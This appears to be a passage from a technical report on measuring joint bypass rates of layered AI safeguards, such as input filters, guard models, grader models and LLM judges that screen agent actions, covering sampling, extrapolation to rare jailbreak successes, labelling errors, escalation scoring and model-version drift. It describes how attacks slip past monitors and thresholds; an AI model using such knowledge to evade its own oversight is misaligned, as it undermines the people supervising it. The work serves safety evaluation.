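A tester can reduce the computation needed for a large sample by running the layers in stages. If the first layer is a filter that needs little computation, the tester can run it on 30,000 attacks and send only the 300 or so that pass to the guard model, which needs more. This gives the same conditional rate as running both layers on every attack, as long as neither layer's verdict depends on the other's. The tester still has to obtain 30,000 attacks that represent those expected in deployment.

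Splitting, another form of staged sampling, makes new attacks from the ones that got through. A tester might write 15 variants of each of the 20 first-layer bypasses in the original example, keep those that also pass the first layer, and run them against the second. If all 300 passed the first layer, the sample would look large enough to show a conditional rate below 1%.

But variants of the same attack are related. If their correlation is 0.2, the effective sample is about 79, and the upper limit with no joint bypasses is 3.7%. Splitting also assumes that the original 20 attacks cover the important ways past the first layer. If they don't include a rare kind of attack that beats both layers, writing more variants of them won't add it.

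### Extrapolating to rarer failures

The remaining approach estimates failures too rare to appear in a test from how close the test came to producing them. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close a query came, so Jones and colleagues use its elicitation probability, the chance that a model gives the harmful reply when it answers the query once. If 1,000 queries are each tried once and none draws a harmful reply, some might still have a one in 1,000 chance of drawing one, and others one in a billion.

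The largest elicitation probability in a set tends to grow with the size of the set. Jones and colleagues found that the growth is often regular enough to extend. They convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

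Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability among the queries. Suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 queries is 0.01% and the highest is 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, bring −ln p to 3.9, so the most effective query should work about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the best one in the test.

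Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were far off, mostly for probabilities so small that the absolute error was still below 0.02. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

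Most of these results measure the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but isn't the chance of useful help in general. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the test reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. With only ten points, one unusual query can change the line's slope.

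Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries by combining this kind of extrapolation with their importance-sampling estimates. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most requests had rewordings in both the test and the deployment set. Forecasting for entirely new requests would be harder.

Neither team applied extrapolation to a stack. Many filters always return the same verdict on the same text, so there is no elicitation probability to measure. A classifier's score could be used instead, because it shows how narrowly the classifier blocked an attack. For two classifiers, the tester would have to extrapolate how close each attack came to passing both at once. Extrapolating each score separately and multiplying the results would again assume that the classifiers fail independently, at failure rates too low to check that assumption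 by counting bypasses.

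## How labels, model versions and scoring rules change the measured overlap

A conditional bypass rate is calculated from a table of counts, and a person or program has to decide every entry. If the decision rule or a model version changes, the measured overlap can change even though the attacks and the stack look the same.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks, reports both a bypass rate and an attack success rate for each safeguard. For a safeguard that checks replies, the bypass rate covers harmful content it failed to detect.

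Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 attacks and an output check catches 15 of the harmful replies. The check misses 5 of the 20 harmful replies, or 25%, but it lets through 85 of all 100 replies, because 80 are refusals that don't need blocking. Multiplying the 25% by an input filter's bypass rate leaves out the model's refusals, since the 25% applies only when the model has complied.

### Errors by the grader

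Most testers use a language model, called a grader, to decide whether a reply is harmful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the grader gave different scores in 17.6% of 6,474 pairs of identical calls, and different harmful-or-harmless labels in 4.7%. If two safeguards both returned the model's reply unchanged, the grader could label it harmful for one and harmless for the other, which would make the safeguards look more diverse than they are. To prevent this, they had the grader judge each distinct reply five times, took the majority label and reused it wherever the same text appeared.

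When the grader's votes on one run were split into two sets, the resulting labels had an average phi of 0.93 instead of 1, even though the replies were identical. Labels from two runs of the same attack had a phi of only 0.62, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack, not the grader.

Labelling errors can push the overlap either way. The first pair of layers in this invented example overlaps heavily, and the second pair is independent:

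| | Bypasses of each layer | Joint bypasses | Conditional rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlapping layers, correct labels** | 100 of 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 0.44 |
| **Overlapping layers, 5% of labels flipped at random** | 140 of 1,000 | 52 | 37% | 0.27 |
| **Independent layers, correct labels** | 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| **Independent layers, 50 harmless requests mislabelled as attacks** | 150 of 1,050 | 60 | 40% | 0.30 |

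Random labeling errors lower phi because the two layers' false bypasses seldom fall on the same attack. Each layer actually stops 900 attacks, so flipping 5% of its labels adds 45 false bypasses and removes 5 real ones.

Counting the same error against both layers raises phi. Both layers correctly let the 50 harmless requests through, but each request counts as a bypass of both. With these errors, the independent pair looks slightly more correlated than the overlapping pair.

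Yang dropped 31 of the 224 candidate actions in the cloud collection because a person disagreed with the label a language model had assigned from a rubric. This removes some shared errors, but it may also remove ambiguous actions that several judges would have missed, which would make the judges look less correlated than they are.

### Replies that the grader would not score

A grader can also refuse to score a reply, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did for 240 of 8,003 replies. Most of these replies (197) came from the more successful of the two automated attack methods. A second grader from another developer judged 152 of those 197 to be successful attacks.

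Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard and raised the phi between repeated runs without a safeguard from 0.620 to 0.685. Phi would probably have risen because the grader tended to refuse on the same requests in each run, which adds matching failures to both lists.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were replies on which the grader's five votes had split or the grader had refused to answer. The researcher found 494 successful attacks and the automated graders found 402. Where the votes had split, the researcher agreed with the majority 56% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researcher labelled 124 replies a second time and gave the same answer for 93% of them.

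Replacing the automated labels with the human ones raised measured attack success by up to six points, depending on the safeguard. The baseline phi moved only to 0.594, and no pair of safeguards without the guard model exceeded it. The conclusion about overlap therefore didn't depend on which labels were used, although the human labels are a weak standard of truth because they came from a single annotator who is also an author.

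*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the opposite bias, that graders overstate attack success. It compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. However, humans labelled only replies that another automated grader had already called harmful, so they could find false successes but not missed ones. The sample also left out most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right. Both results can therefore be correct for the replies each team checked.

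The paper recommends multiplying the reported attack success by the grader's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This corrects only for false successes. On Alotaibi and Ahmed's 618 replies, the automated graders reported 65% success with a precision of 85%. The correction would have lowered the estimate to 55%, further from the 80% the human found, because the graders missed more real successes than they falsely reported.

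False successes matter most when the attacker gets many attempts. If a grader wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, and its errors are independent, a request that gets 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. A stack that never failed would then appear to fail on most requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack method based on repeated sampling gained disproportionately from these errors. It advises testers to collect several apparent successes per request before counting it as broken.

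### Sending an action to a person

In Yang's study, a warning counts as a miss because the action still runs. Sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a catch only if a reviewer exists and rejects the action, and the study had no reviewer.

GPT-5.5 escalated far more of the dangerous actions than any other gate. Its miss rate is 1.4% if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The choice changes every measure of its overlap with Haiku:

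| | Sending to a reviewer counts as a catch | Counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 missed** | 8 | 55 |
| **Haiku missed** | 59 | 76 |
| **Both missed** | 6 | 31 |
| **GPT-5.5's conditional rate, given a Haiku miss** | 10% | 41% |
| **Haiku's conditional rate, given a GPT-5.5 miss** | 75% | 56% |
| **Observed ÷ predicted joint misses** | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| **Phi** | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The conditional rate quadruples in one direction and falls in the other, even though every verdict is the same in both columns. The overlap grew according to one of the last two rows but not the other.

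Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by the scoring choice, and in each case counting escalations as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. Some of these conclusions were only weakened. As a fourth judge, for example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were escalations, so it still added 13 blocked actions. Its accuracy is a clearer reversal, since GPT-5.5 went from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one once escalations no longer counted as catches.

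A developer with reviewers can estimate a figure between the two extremes of counting every review request as a block and counting none. For Haiku and GPT-5.5, the joint count rises from 6 to 31 because on 25 actions neither judge blocked and at least one asked for a review. If reviewers stop 80% of these actions, 5 of the 25 run and the joint count is 11. The reviewers are then another layer with their own conditional bypass rate, which the developer has to measure on the actions that reviewers receive.

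### Which model answered

When a safeguard is a commercial language model, testers may not know which model they are testing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of about ten actions each, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal, and two left other traces in the transcript. The other 36 were visible only in a field that records which model answered each call.

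The mix of model versions also differed between collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection, 50% in the largest collection and 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. A difference in Opus's overlap between collections could therefore come from the actions or from the model version.

Yang had planned to keep only the verdicts from whichever version answered most batches, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the main analysis uses all 560. Split by version, the phi between Opus and the rules is 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8. Both are close to zero, so the finding of no detectable correlation between Opus and the rules still holds. But the 49% conditional rate for Opus after a miss by Haiku comes from a mixture of the two versions, which nobody can deploy on purpose.

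Yang later collected the verdicts again with the model version fixed on every call. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. In the original data, Sonnet missed 43 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, or 73%. In the new data, Haiku missed 49 actions, so Sonnet's conditional miss rate is at most 21 of 49, or 43%.

The per-layer rates also varied when the model version stayed the same. Opus 4.8 missed 72 actions in this collection and 48 in an earlier one, which had the same recorded version but used different instructions and larger batches. When Yang gave each Claude judge about 100 of the actions one at a time, 6% to 12% of that judge's verdicts switched between miss and catch.

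The pattern of overlap changed less. Under the stricter scoring, pairs of judges with fixed versions were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to 1.88 to 2.18, close to the original results. This is good evidence that the contrast between rules and judges doesn't depend on one model release, but it doesn't justify reusing a conditional rate after an update.

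The model name in a request may not identify a version. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" from DeepSeek's service, and a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 calls. There is no record of which model returned the GPT-5.5 verdicts, so a version change there could not be detected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its tests partly because developers update or withdraw them without notice.

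### Moving a threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which they block. Suppose two classifiers score the same attacks, the scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If the developer tightens both thresholds together, the overlap changes as follows:

| Each layer's bypass rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate | Observed ÷ predicted | Phi |
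|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 33% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| **10%** | 3.2% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| **1%** | 0.13% | 13% | 13 | 0.12 |

The classifiers and the attacks are the same in every row. Multiplying the layers' bypass rates gives almost the right joint bypass rate in the first row but is wrong by a factor of 13 in the last, even though, judging by phi, the layers become more independent as they get stricter.

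If the developer starts from the middle row and tightens only the first layer, cutting its bypass rate from 10% to 1%, the second layer's conditional bypass rate rises from 32% to 52%. The attacks that still get past the first layer are the ones it scores as least harmful, and the second layer gives many of them low scores too.

A false-alarm rate identifies a threshold only if the tester also names the harmless texts used to measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At that setting, the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main benchmark and 15% in another set. If a developer instead set the threshold to block 1% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, the probe would be much more permissive and the overlap figures would differ.

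A tester who saves the scores from a fixed set of attacks can recalculate the overlap at any threshold, but this doesn't work when the attacker adapts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, the middle probe blocked prompts scoring above −5.2, and the highest score among 300 adapted prompts was −10.5. Lowering the threshold to −11 would have blocked at least one of those prompts, but the attacker's search would probably have found others with lower scores.

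### Clues in the test data

Test items sometimes contain information that a deployed safeguard would never receive, such as the human-written descriptions that Yang hid from the judges. To measure the effect of these descriptions, Yang gave the DeepSeek judge 819 actions from two of the collections, once with the description and once without.

In the cloud collection, DeepSeek missed 7 of the 87 dangerous actions when tested without the descriptions and none with them, counting escalations as misses. The descriptions also cut its false alarms on harmless actions from 22% to 9%. In the other collection they made almost no difference. Someone who had tested only the cloud actions with their descriptions would have found no joint misses between DeepSeek and any other layer, so DeepSeek would have seemed to complement any stack perfectly.

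The testing software can also give judges clues. In Yang's first attempt to collect new verdicts, the software added the titles of nine project notes to each judge's instructions. The titles named the project but didn't include any labels. Yang collected the verdicts again without the titles, and 93% to 98% of the results in the cloud collection stayed the same when escalations were counted as catches.

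### What a report has to state

A reader who wants to check a conditional bypass rate needs to know:

- where the attacks came from, who labelled them, whether the developers had used them to improve any layer, and what text each layer received;
- whether the attacker adapted to the safeguards, and how many attempts the attacker had;
- which version of the protected model, and of every model used as a safeguard or grader, answered each call;
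- each layer's threshold and the texts used to set it;
- what counts as a bypass, including how the tester scored warnings, escalations and replies that the grader refused to judge;
- the raw counts, which for two layers means all four cells of the table and for more layers means every combination of verdicts;
- how many times the tester ran each attack, and how much the results differed between runs.

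Opus missed 29 of the 59 dangerous actions that Haiku missed and 30 of the 501 that Haiku caught. The 560 actions were written in advance and were not adapted to the judges, who did not receive the descriptions. The judges saw about ten actions per call and gave each action one of four verdicts, so neither judge has a numerical threshold. Warnings count as misses and escalations as catches. Haiku 4.5 made all of the Haiku judgments, while Opus 5 judged 279 of the actions and Opus 4.8 judged the other 281.

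Yang publishes the verdicts and the record of which model answered, so anyone can recalculate these rates under either scoring rule. The text of the cloud actions is available only on request because it contains working attack commands. Readers need that text to check whether the actions were labeled correctly.
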